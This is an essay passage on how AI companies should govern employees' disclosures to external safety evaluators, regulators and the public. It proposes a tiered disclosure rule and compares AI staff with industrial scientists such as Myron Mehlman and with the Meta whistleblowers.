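The hardest cases involve an employee who shares secrets with someone whose job is to check the company. Suppose the engineer mentions the second run while helping an external evaluator. To explain why rephrasing works, she also describes the design of the model's safety filter. The evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement, but nobody authorised the engineer to discuss either subject.

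The company can reasonably object, because the evaluator's staff may later work for a rival and the filter's design could help an attacker. Negotiating what an evaluator may see would also be pointless if any employee could disclose more. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said after the October dismissals that the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. Bullock withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers.

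The engineer has a reasonable defence too. If managers must approve every fact she shares, the evaluator will learn only what they choose to reveal, and she may have to ask permission from the person who left out the second run. Telling an evaluator who has promised confidentiality is also far less risky than telling a newspaper.

Her two disclosures should be treated differently. The second run bears directly on whether the published claim is misleading, and the company has little legitimate reason to hide it from someone checking that claim. The filter's design is more sensitive, and she could have told the evaluator to ask the company about it. The third principle of the Right to Warn letter would lead to the same result, because it lets staff approach an independent organisation as long as they protect trade secrets.

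The second disclosure is still unauthorised if she made it in good faith, but good faith should affect the penalty. If her instructions were vague, a warning would be fairer than dismissal. If her manager had told her in writing not to discuss the filter, the company would have a much stronger case for dismissing her. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information behind the October dismissals concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, that information may be more like the filter than the second run, but the description is too general to show how sensitive it was.

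### What a clear rule would have to specify

A rule that says "handle sensitive information responsibly" would not have helped the engineer. She needs to know which information she can give to whom. For her case, a workable rule might look like this:

| What she knows | External evaluator checking the claim | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her opinion of the published test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
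| The 60 per cent result | Yes | Yes | If an independent reviewer finds that the company has not dealt with her concern by a set deadline |
| The requests that got past the safeguards | Yes, through a secure channel | Yes, through a secure channel | Not while they still work |
| The safety filter's design | With approval | If it bears on the danger | No |
| Customers' conversations | With identifying details removed | With identifying details removed, unless the law requires more | No |

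The rule would also have to name the channels she may use and someone who can answer questions quickly, since an evaluator may have only a few weeks. That person should not be responsible for the safety claim under review. American policy on dangerous pathogens offers a precedent. According to Epstein, a 2013 framework for H5N1 research required a government department above the funding agency to review certain proposals, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. An AI developer could give the decision to a board committee, with an appeal to someone outside the company.

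A company should apply changes to its limits on employee speech only to future conduct. Korbak and colleagues write that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. The company should also tell an employee in writing what she is accused of, hear her answer before deciding, and reserve dismissal for serious or repeated violations.

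A developer that writes such a rule can interpret it in its own favour. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. The pathogen policies have a similar weakness, because they cover government-funded research but not privately funded laboratories. A regulator could require developers to adopt a disclosure rule and could hear appeals itself, but it would need enough technical staff to tell a trade secret from an embarrassing test result.

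### Are industrial scientists a better comparison?

Comparing AI developers' staff with academics may seem odd, because the developers are companies. Like those staff, scientists at tobacco, oil and drug companies study products their employer sells, have no tenure, and usually lose access to the evidence when they leave. Drug companies appear in the academic record mainly as sponsors who threatened researchers. In employment terms, an engineer at an AI developer is closer to Gilbert Mayor, the company researcher who reanalysed Betty Dong's data, than to Dong, who worked for a university.

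Mobil fired the toxicologist Myron Mehlman after he warned managers about benzene in petrol. His case is a good test of the comparison because a jury examined it and rejected Mobil's stated reason. Mehlman had raised the problem inside the company, so Mobil would not have needed a non-disparagement clause or a confidentiality agreement to punish him. His case is closer than Dong's to Aschenbrenner's account of his own dismissal, though no court has tested that account.

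The comparison fits less well on checking the evidence, because outsiders cannot buy and test an unreleased AI model the way any competent laboratory could have bought the petrol and measured the benzene. Evan Hubinger could also publicly agree with Jacob Coxon's warning and keep a senior job at Anthropic, which Mobil's treatment of Mehlman would not have suggested. AI developers also employ researchers who, like academic scientists, expect to publish and to discuss their work with outsiders.

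A dispute at Meta is more recent but less settled. Six whistleblowers were behind allegations, presented at a US Senate hearing in September 2025, that the company had buried research on child safety. Two of them testified and four stayed anonymous. Two of the anonymous four, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, have since come forward and alleged retaliation, according to a letter to Meta from Senator Grassley. These are allegations, and Meta also develops AI, so the case isn't evidence of how a separate industry behaves. Mehlman's case is a better guide to what may happen to an employee who warns her managers, and the disputes over Dong's and Olivieri's trials are better evidence of what happens when outsiders need a company's cooperation to check its claims.
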